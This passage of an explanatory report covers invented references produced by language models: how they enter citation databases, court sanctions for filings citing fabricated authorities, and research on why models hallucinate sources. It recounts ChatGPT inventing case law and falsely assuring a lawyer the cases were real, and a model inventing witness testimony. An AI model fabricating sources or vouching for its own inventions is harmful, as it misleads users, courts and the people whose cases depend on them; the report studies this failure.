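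AI is therefore very likely the main cause of the overall rise, but a single invented reference is much weaker evidence that the author who cited it used AI. Sakai and colleagues point out that the author may have copied it from a database or another paper.

### Who gets the credit

Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. The real researchers credited in invented references tend to be well established. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match a real researcher in the field. When they did match one, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and was somewhat more likely to have a male name.

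Part of this difference may come from how the team identified people. It linked names to papers on similar subjects, so the work of several researchers with the same common name could be credited to one person, and models may favour common names. However, the real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If a model suggested many of those too, its effect on who gets cited extends well beyond the invented references.

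In early 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a paper attributed to him that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that it was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and the journal corrected it in March.

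### How an invented paper enters the databases

Google Scholar counts citations by extracting the references from each paper and matching them to works it already lists. Tay explains that when Google Scholar can't find a match, it may create a new record marked "[CITATION]". The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it can still accumulate citations. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get a record because somebody cited it.

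Other authors can then find the entry and cite it too. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar record for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang at ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, yet more than one later paper cites it. The free version of ChatGPT made the same mistake when Tay asked it about the work with 43 citations. It searched the web, found a journal page that cited the work and concluded that the work was real.

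Zhao's team found that Google Scholar entries known only from other papers' reference lists have become steadily more common since 2024. These entries also make invented references harder to count. The team treats a title as real once three works have cited it, so its estimate leaves out the most widely cited invented references.

According to Tay, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex appear not to create records for references they can't match. Their software can still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, which adds a false citation to that paper's count. Corrections could stop some invented references from being copied from published papers, but when Topaz's group checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

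## What have courts found when filings cite invented authorities?

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for any invented authority in it, no matter which program produced it. The penalty depends partly on what the signer does once somebody questions the source. The most common outcome is a warning, but American judges have also removed lawyers from cases, held one in contempt and imposed more than $100,000 in penalties in a single dispute. By October 2026, the main public database listed 2,184 court decisions about AI-invented material. That count shows the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure the share of filings affected.

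### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused this limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

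Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. It invented cases when he asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, without having read any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered the lawyers who had cited them to file copies. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but the lawyers still filed the excerpts ChatGPT had written, and said these were what an unnamed "online database" made available. They did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

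With that admission, Schwartz submitted undated screenshots of a conversation in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. In May, Schwartz presented these answers as assurances that had misled him. In June, he said instead that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

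Castel treated the change of story as further evidence of bad faith. The change also makes it uncertain whether ChatGPT's assurances led to a false filing. The screenshots show that asking a model about its own citation does not verify it, since the model can repeat the invention and add a false location for it. Schwartz could have found out whether the cases existed by asking someone with a Westlaw account.

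Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders.

The lawyers' later conduct also mattered because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, without a request from Avianca. A judge who does so must find bad faith, not just poor research, before imposing sanctions. Castel found it in the lawyers' efforts to avoid learning the truth and in several false statements. LoDuca, for instance, had obtained extra time by claiming to be on vacation when Schwartz was the one away. Castel kept the fine modest because the lawyers were sincerely embarrassed, had not acted for financial gain and had no disciplinary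 history.

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

Most of the later cases also involve invented case law, but a lawyer in New Mexico filed invented testimony. Stephen Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for it. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

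The resulting brief contained testimony from four witnesses who do not exist, two of them police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, adds that the brief attributed false testimony to three other people. One supposedly said Sandoval had threatened him. Other invented passages described the shooter's clothing. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's past decisions.

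ChatGPT had at least some of the trial record to work from, so this case is evidence against the idea that models invent only when they have nothing to consult. The evidence is weak, because it is unclear from Aarons's account how complete or readable the transcript was. A bad transcript could explain a garbled name, but probably not four extra witnesses. The case also shows that legal databases are a limited safeguard, since a lawyer can check testimony only against the trial record.

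In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and barred him from appearing before it until disciplinary proceedings end. Aarons had not told his client that the brief contained false statements, and the justices wrote that he showed "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". He told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. The court struck all the briefs, so Sandoval's appeal has to start again with a public defender.

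### Real cases with invented quotations

Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer appealing a client's drug sentence, cited only real authorities, but his briefs contained invented quotations from them. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, says Howe had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool built into Westlaw, and then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

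The judges looked up three quotations in the brief and found that none appeared in the source cited or in any other authority they could locate. The brief also got two earlier decisions wrong. It said one had reversed a longer sentence for a leading role in a crime, when the earlier court had upheld that sentence. It quoted the other as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, when that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

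The three quotations are fabricated sources, and the two misdescribed decisions are misgrounded citations. An existence check would have caught neither problem, because every case and guideline Howe cited is real. The Sixth Circuit wrote that this "does not absolve him". The judges appreciated his prompt admission and noted that he had never been disciplined in 40 years of practice, but they removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

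The opinion cites the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning about tools from trusted legal publishers. That study tested legal research systems with retrieval in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes. Those rates count wrong answers and misgrounded citations as well as invented cases, so they don't mean that up to a third of the cases were fake. They also predate newer products such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal, launched in August 2025. Howe's brief shows that the kinds of error the study measured had not disappeared, but one brief can't show how common they still are.

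### Who notices

In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers were the first to find that the cases were missing. Likewise, when Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, filed an emergency motion containing errors in a bankruptcy case on April 9, 2026, another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted them. The errors included inaccurate citations and misquotations of the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

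The partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, learned of the problem on a Thursday evening and wrote to the judge that Saturday. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), he admitted to AI hallucinations and attached a schedule correcting each error. Schwartz and LoDuca had taken ten weeks to admit as much. The firm told the judge that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Its staff had not followed them, and a further review before filing missed the errors. The firm had far more money and better databases than Schwartz's, but it made a similar mistake three years after *Mata*.

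Government lawyers have also filed fabricated material. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff, who was challenging a change to the drugs that the military health plan covers, pointed out that a federal attorney's response contained fabricated quotations and misstated what several cases had decided. The judge checked the response and agreed.

This safeguard depends on at least one side checking the citations. In a Mississippi contract case, both sides cited invented cases. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed lawyers from the case in June 2026 after discovering that both sides had used AI. Aycock had already ordered a lawyer in another case to pay more than $20,000 in December 2025 over fabricated citations and quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000,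 Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). That penalty evidently was not enough to make the lawyers in the contract case check their citations.

### Courts outside the United States

Courts elsewhere faced the problem before Castel ruled in *Mata*. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a May 2023 decision by Western Australia's Court of Appeal. A man representing himself had cited authorities that, in the judges' words, "do not exist; they are fictitious". The judges suspected he had help from a program such as ChatGPT but did not decide whether he had. They dismissed the appeal on its merits and imposed no penalty.

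Lawyers can expect less leniency. In November 2025, the UK's Upper Tribunal ruled in *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an immigration matter. Charlotin records that the lawyer's material included one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, and that there was a referral to the profession's regulator. A referral can be much more serious for a lawyer than a fine of a few thousand dollars, because the regulator may restrict or end the lawyer's right to practise.

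A day later, a tribunal in British Columbia found that a lawyer had relied on a statute that does not exist, the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". According to Charlotin, the tribunal simply declined to consider it.

### What the case count shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a public database of decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material. Simon Willison, a software developer, had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) counted 116 cases from 12 countries in the database, 20 of them from the month he was writing.

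The list has grown quickly since. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. The legal software company Vaquill reports that it reached 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,184 by October 10. That is about five additions a day between May and October, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin had only recently found. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are American.

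An earlier version of the list, showing 50 decisions from two weeks in January 2026, gives some idea of who files this material. The person at fault had no lawyer in 28 decisions, was a lawyer in 21, and was a prosecutor in one. Charlotin recorded at least one fabricated case in 47 of the 50, so the database mostly covers outright invention rather than misread precedents. The sample is too small to establish the split for the whole database. It also can't show which group is more careless, because that depends on how many filings each group makes with AI.

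The total has the same problem, because Charlotin counts decisions and nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings they came from. If the number of lawyers using AI tripled while the tools became half as likely to invent a case, the count would still rise. It would also rise if judges and opponents began to check more often, as they probably have.

The database omits many incidents. A fake citation produces no decision if nobody notices it or if a lawyer withdraws it before the judge rules. A judge may also ignore a bad citation and decide the case on other grounds. Charlotin says the database does not cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations, so the true number of affected filings must be higher than 2,184, perhaps much higher.

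The evidence that AI was responsible is often indirect. In 44 of the 50 January decisions, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "Implied", meaning nobody had confirmed that one was used. Inferring that one was used is usually reasonable, since few people would make up a case with a plausible name and page number by hand. In one of the other six decisions, a person without a lawyer had openly submitted a "Legal Analysis Report" from ChatGPT. But in at least one entry, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's own citation-checking software identified them.

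### Penalties and candour

Of the 50 January decisions, 21 ended in a warning, and 16 of those warnings went to people without a lawyer. Only five decisions required payment. In four others the court had so far only ordered the filer to explain, so the number requiring payment may rise. One Florida lawyer had to pay $7,000 in costs and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

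Fines from American judges are often a few thousand dollars, but the amount can rise steeply when the lawyer also has to cover the other side's costs. A judge in New York ended a case because of one attorney's false citations and later ordered the attorney to pay almost $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The attorney had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they first tried to collect.

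The Sixth Circuit imposed the largest of these penalties in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), three weeks before *Farris*. Two Tennessee lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations across three appeals. In one example from LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the briefs repeatedly attributed a sentence about frivolous claims to a decision that does not contain it and is about how to set lawyers' fees. The sanctions came to over $100,000, according to Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*.

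Lawyers who are candid about invented citations often fare better. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in Delaware broke professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 because she had failed to check a reply brief that AI had largely written and was "not forthcoming" when the judges asked about it.

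An apology does not guarantee leniency. A Connecticut judge fined a lawyer $3,500 and found "subjective bad faith" even though the lawyer had expressed remorse and promised to check more carefully, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*. Howe was candid from the start and still lost the client and the fee. The cases differ in too many other ways, such as the number of false citations and the harm to the client, to show how much an early admission helps.

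Some judges accept that the signer was not at fault. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case, and the citation had come from Bloomberg Law, a research and news service. Charlotin records that the court found the lawyer neither reckless nor dishonest and refused to impose sanctions. This is hard to reconcile fully with *Farris*, where the errors also came from an established publisher's product. One difference is that Howe knew he was filing an AI draft and was responsible for two whole briefs rather than one citation.

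### Why an invented case is worse than a weak argument

American courts had most of the rules they needed before ChatGPT existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. Some courts have since added rules that require filers to verify that their authorities exist, but the duty to check applies even where they haven't.

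Under Rule 11, misreading a precedent or defending a theory that will almost certainly lose is not enough for a sanction. The other side can read the same precedent and explain the mistake, and the judge can decide who is right. They can't do this with an invented case because there is no precedent to read. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law and can't be the basis for an argument to change the law. Relying on one is therefore an abuse of the adversary system, even if the argument it supports might have been respectable on other grounds.

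Opponents and judges waste time searching for invented cases, and the client may lose the benefit of real precedents. Invented opinions also attribute to real judges words they never wrote. Castel worried, too, that a litigant might one day defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Forging a federal judge's signature is a crime in the United States. The lawyers in *Mata* had not broken that law, because the opinions carried no signatures, but Castel saw similar dangers in the fake opinions.

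The duty under Rule 11 continues after filing. A lawyer who learns that a case doesn't exist but leaves it in a pending motion is legally still arguing it, so the ten weeks of silence in *Mata* counted against the lawyers separately from the original mistake. When the opponent, rather than the court, seeks sanctions, the rule gives the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the lawyer does neither, the opponent needs to show only that the filing was unreasonable, not that the lawyer acted in bad faith.

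A court can find bad faith without proof that a lawyer knew a case was fake, if the lawyer was aware of a high probability that it was and deliberately avoided finding out. Castel applied this test to the lawyers and found that Schwartz met it once he had searched for *Varghese* without success. Castel made no finding about what ChatGPT might have "known".

Courts can punish lawyers for citing invented authorities without deciding where the citations came from. Briefly's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* notes that the judges in *Whiting* made no express finding that the lawyers had used AI. The judges relied on a separate rule for appeals, and Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* quotes their conclusion that the fake citations were "misconduct in arguing the appeal". Because whoever signs a filing is responsible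 for it whether or not AI was used, judges rarely need to ask why a model invented a case, and their decisions contain little evidence about it.

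## Why do models produce references to works that do not exist?

The simplest explanation is that the model has no suitable reference in memory, so it writes something that looks like one. This would explain why models invent more references on obscure subjects and almost none when they can read a list of real papers. But in most cases a suitable paper probably did appear in the training data, and the model either encountered it too few times to retain the whole reference or retained it and failed to retrieve it. Missing knowledge also doesn't explain why a model invents a reference when it could say that it has none.

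### Errors that a base model cannot avoid

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a well-calibrated base model will produce some falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. The proof covers "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that no rule predicts. Unlike the answer to a sum, what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday can't be worked out, so a model that hasn't read about it can only guess.

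Suppose the training data contain a million statements about lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that no other statement mentions. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic statistical method, uses that 20% share as the estimated chance that the next statement will report a lunch missing from the data. A fact that appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so a large number of such facts suggests that many more are missing.

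The proof also relies on calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, statements that a calibrated language model produces with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with the same frequency. Since one in five new statements will report an unseen lunch, about a fifth of the model's statements must also be about unseen lunches. The training data doesn't show which of these lunches happened, and plausible lunches that never happened far outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

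In symbols, the bound is:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the share of the model's statements that are false, and MF is the share of the n training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Mis(g, p) measures how far the model g is from being calibrated to p, the real frequencies of the facts. There are at least e^s falsehoods for every fact, and δ is the largest chance that the bound fails. If δ is 1% and there are a million falsehoods per fact, the last two terms come to about 0.65 percentage points in the lunch example. At least 19.3% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunches would therefore be false.

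A badly calibrated model can fabricate less than a well-calibrated one. A model that only repeated descriptions of lunches from its training data would never be wrong, but it would predict new text poorly, and pre-training rewards good prediction.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false output stayed below the share of facts that appeared once because miscalibration rose too.

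The researchers then repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which made the models overconfident about the repeated facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The same method worked on larger language models, though not in every setting. These results support the theory for film facts and short biographies, but neither experiment involved references.

### Why the bound does not cover references

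The theorem doesn't explain invented references, as Kalai and Vempala point out. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their university's website and in several indexes, so very few references should appear only once in the training data, except those to papers published in the last day or so. If the share of facts seen once is near zero, the theorem's minimum error rate is also near zero.

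Kalai and Vempala did not count references in a real training set, so this is an argument about what the training data probably contain. The argument is still reasonable, and it implies that a base model could in principle learn to reproduce references without inventing any.

They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but it must also use them to store everything else it has learned. Their proof also assumes that the model writes without a prompt. They expect more hallucination when a prompt asks about something the training data hardly cover, which may happen when a user demands fifteen papers on a narrow topic.

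*Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers more causes of error by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a valid answer. The other is to look at a candidate answer and say whether it is valid, given a mix of half valid answers and half random errors. Any language model can do the second task if one counts an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that:

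error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration error

The last two terms are small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones and the model is well calibrated. A base model that misclassifies 10% of the candidates will then generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

This result can apply to references even if each one appears many times in the training data. If a model has stored a real title so faintly that it gives the title no more probability than an invented one, it will misclassify the title as invented and tend to write invented ones too. The paper lists "poor models", a category that includes models with limited capacity, as a cause of error separate from facts missing from the data. In an example close to an invented reference, it reports asking three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.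 They gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong.

The inequality holds in only one direction. A model that recognised every real title could still write false ones, so the proof does not show that better recognition would stop models from inventing titles. The proof also applies only to models that stay calibrated, as base models tend to. It does not cover, for example, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know", which never hallucinates.

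### How well known a paper has to be

If weak storage is the problem, models should reproduce famous papers better than obscure ones. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

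Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the paper's citation count on Google Scholar (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi estimates that the model starts to shift from piecing a reference together to recalling it at about 90 citations. All the references with almost perfect details were to papers with at least 1,248 citations.

These thresholds are rough, because they come from one model and 100 references in one discipline. Errors also occur above the upper threshold. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, year and final author for a paper on retrieval with 12,218 citations. But the lower threshold suggests that appearing more than once in the training data is not nearly enough for a model to reproduce a reference accurately. A paper with 50 citations will usually appear in the data many times, and GPT-4.1 still tended to get parts of its reference wrong.

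The model often got the title and first author right even for papers with modest citation counts, but it rarely got the co-authors or journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. One would expect this if the model learns from repetition, because people often mention a paper by its title and first author but seldom list all the authors outside a bibliography.

The publication year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi thinks the model guesses a year from when the topic was most active. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4.1 copied the year from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four of the faulty references that the paper examines in detail are dated 2023.

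Some errors came from confusing well-known papers with one another. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which doesn't exist, although other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. The model had plenty of relevant information but combined it incorrectly. Chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications, may often arise this way.

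### Which parts of a reference go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They collected 108,000 references by asking nine models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. Software compared every field with the OpenAlex database, and an AI model with web search re-examined the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93%.

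Every model got the authors wrong more often than any other field, no matter how many references the prompt requested. Citation style made no measurable difference. The table shows the share of references in which Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model on every field, got each field right.

| Field | 5 references requested | 10 requested | 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
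| Title | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Year | 43.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Venue | 39.8% | 39.3% | 38.6% |
| DOI | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| "Total" | 10.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The paper doesn't define "Total", but it appears to mean that every field is right. If the five fields were right or wrong independently, the share of fully correct references at 15 per request would be 0.131 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.386 × 0.535, or about 0.4%. The actual share is 8.0%, around 18 times as high. When the model got the authors right, it got the other fields right about 61% of the time (8.0 out of 13.1). So the model tends either to reproduce a whole reference correctly or to get most of it wrong.

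The scoring accounts for part of this pattern, since an invented paper fails on every field at once. But if the errors were independent slips in the details of real papers, far fewer references would be completely right. Many references were still only partly right. Even among those with the right title, no more than a fifth were right in every field.

The DOI figures may be too high, because the software looked up the DOI first and may have counted it as correct if it led to any real paper. This would explain why Qwen2.5-32B scored higher on DOIs than on titles. Chen and colleagues think instead that the model has memorised an unusual number of identifiers. Leaving DOIs out of the calculation raises the expected share only to 0.8%, so the conclusion holds either way.

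Author lists are probably the weakest field partly because each contains several facts. If a model gets each name right 80% of the time, independently, it will get all six names in a list right only 26% of the time. Topaz and colleagues found the same weakness in biomedicine, where nearly half of the verifiable references had a wrong author list, while 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year. In the faulty lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented.

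Naming a real paper and describing it correctly are partly separate abilities. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named verifiable papers almost equally often, but Opus 4.6 got the papers' authors right 78.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

### Longer lists and different training

Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues asked for more references. The drop was small for Qwen2.5-32B but large for some other models. For Mistral Small, the share of correct titles fell from 52.7% with 5 references to 34.1% with 15. The first two references in a list were the most reliable, and accuracy changed little from the third onwards. The models seem to start with the papers they can reproduce most accurately and soon run out of them.

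Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they requested 10, 20 or 30 references. This may be partly because the reliable references come first. Two good references make up 40% of a list of five, 20% of a list of ten and 7% of a list of thirty, so most of the decline in their share should happen before the list reaches ten.

Accuracy also varied by topic, with Qwen2.5-32B getting almost no titles right on some topics and over 90% right on others. Only the topic changed between prompts, so this fits well with the explanation that models invent references when they lack knowledge.

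The study also compared the base version of one model, Qwen3-30B, with its assistant version. When asked for 15 references, the two versions were within three percentage points of each other on every field, so post-training apparently did little to change which references the model could recall. But both versions had to fill in the list, so the comparison can't show whether post-training makes a model more likely to invent references when it can't recall real ones.

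Recall was worse, however, in versions of two Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The 14-billion-parameter version got 0.4% of its references completely right, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary assistant version, and the 32-billion-parameter version got 3.0%, compared with 8.0%. The extra training may have overwritten some of what the models had memorised.

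### What happens inside the model

When a model writes a false reference, its internal activity might still distinguish that reference from a true one. To test this, Chen and colleagues fed references written by Qwen2.5-32B back into the model and recorded its activity as it processed each field. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether the field was wrong.

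The probes worked well on topics absent from their training data, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a wrong field a higher score than a right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one field performed close to chance on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors in authors, titles and other fields separately.

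Simpler explanations could account for some of this. The probe for years worked best at the second of 64 layers, before the model had done much processing, so the probe may have learned that certain years are more often wrong. A probe trained on the words of a title might fail on a DOI because a DOI is mostly digits. The probes transferred noticeably better between fields in Mistral Small, so the separation is not a general property of language models.

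The probes also read the model's activity on the words of the reference, so they can't show that the model had a warning signal before it began to write them. And even if a classifier can detect a signal, that doesn't mean the model knows the reference is false.

The researchers then looked for individual neurons that were more active when a field was wrong. They selected between 30 and 224 for each field, out of about 1.77 million. When they multiplied the activity of the title neurons by four, the share of correct titles fell from 76.3% to 4.7%. Accuracy also fell for each of the other four fields when they amplified that field's neurons. They didn't amplify randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so some of the drop may come from disrupting the model in general.

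Switching the selected neurons off had mixed effects:

| Field | Normal model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by about six percentage points each, DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. Each test used only about 100 references, so each improvement amounts to six or seven references. The comparison with random neurons looks better but narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.062). The abstract's claim that suppression improves performance "across fields" is too strong. The neurons may well contribute to errors, but these results don't show that switching them off would be a useful remedy.

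### Knowledge that the model fails to use

Sometimes a model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) factual questions, such as where a person was born. In a substantial fraction of the cases where the model's first word was wrong, they could read the first piece of the correct answer from the model's middle layers, where it scored higher than other answers of the same type. By the final layer, another word scored higher than the correct one.

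Rephrasing the request sometimes produced the right answer. When the researchers raised the final support for the right word to the level typical of successful answers, most of the models also started most of their previously failed answers correctly. But most of the full answers were still wrong, evidently because the rest of the answer was missing or equally hard to retrieve.

This experiment did not involve references, and a reference is much longer than a birthplace. If the same thing happens with references, models sometimes invent one when they could have cited a real paper under a slightly different prompt. Retrieval would help in those cases too.

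### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

A model that lacks a reference can still reply that it has none. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, a group of internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts, leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features for known people and known answers suppress that default, and the model answers.

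The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it replied that he plays chess. This is good evidence that the features help determine whether the model answers, although the researchers often had to change them by much more than they vary naturally.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. The model declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous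 researcher.

The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as a sign that it could name one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a sensible guess. The paper is real, so this is a false attribution, but the same mistake could produce an invented title when the model doesn't recall a famous paper. This is one example from one small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

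A model recalls more real papers on a familiar subject, but a familiar name may also make it answer when it has no paper to recall. Asking about moderately famous researchers could therefore be especially risky, since the model is likely to recognise their names but not to have memorised much of their work.

The Batson example also shows that missing knowledge isn't enough to make a model invent a reference, since the model had no paper to offer and didn't make one up. Claude Opus 4.8 likewise declined about half of the requests from Topaz and colleagues.

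Naboulsi draws a testable prediction from the missing-knowledge account. A model can't retrieve a real reference if the work is too obscure for it to have memorised, or if no such work exists. If it invents sources only because it can't retrieve real ones, it should behave in much the same way in both cases. A clear difference would point to another cause, such as what the model learned to do in post-training.

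## Does training a model as an assistant teach it to invent sources?

Post-training makes a model much more likely to invent sources, mainly because the model starts citing sources far more often. In a study that followed three models from base version to finished assistant, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from under 10% to between 41% and 53%. Among the answers that cited anything, the share with an invented citation changed much less. No one has shown that developers caused the rise by rewarding answers that look well sourced, because a model that had simply learned to do what users ask would behave in much the same way.

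### Why training might reward invented sources

Suppose an evaluator compares two answers to a medical question. Both contain the same claim, but one supports it with three references, while in the other the model admits that it has no source. An evaluator who doesn't look up the references can't tell whether they are real, and will probably choose the answer that includes them.

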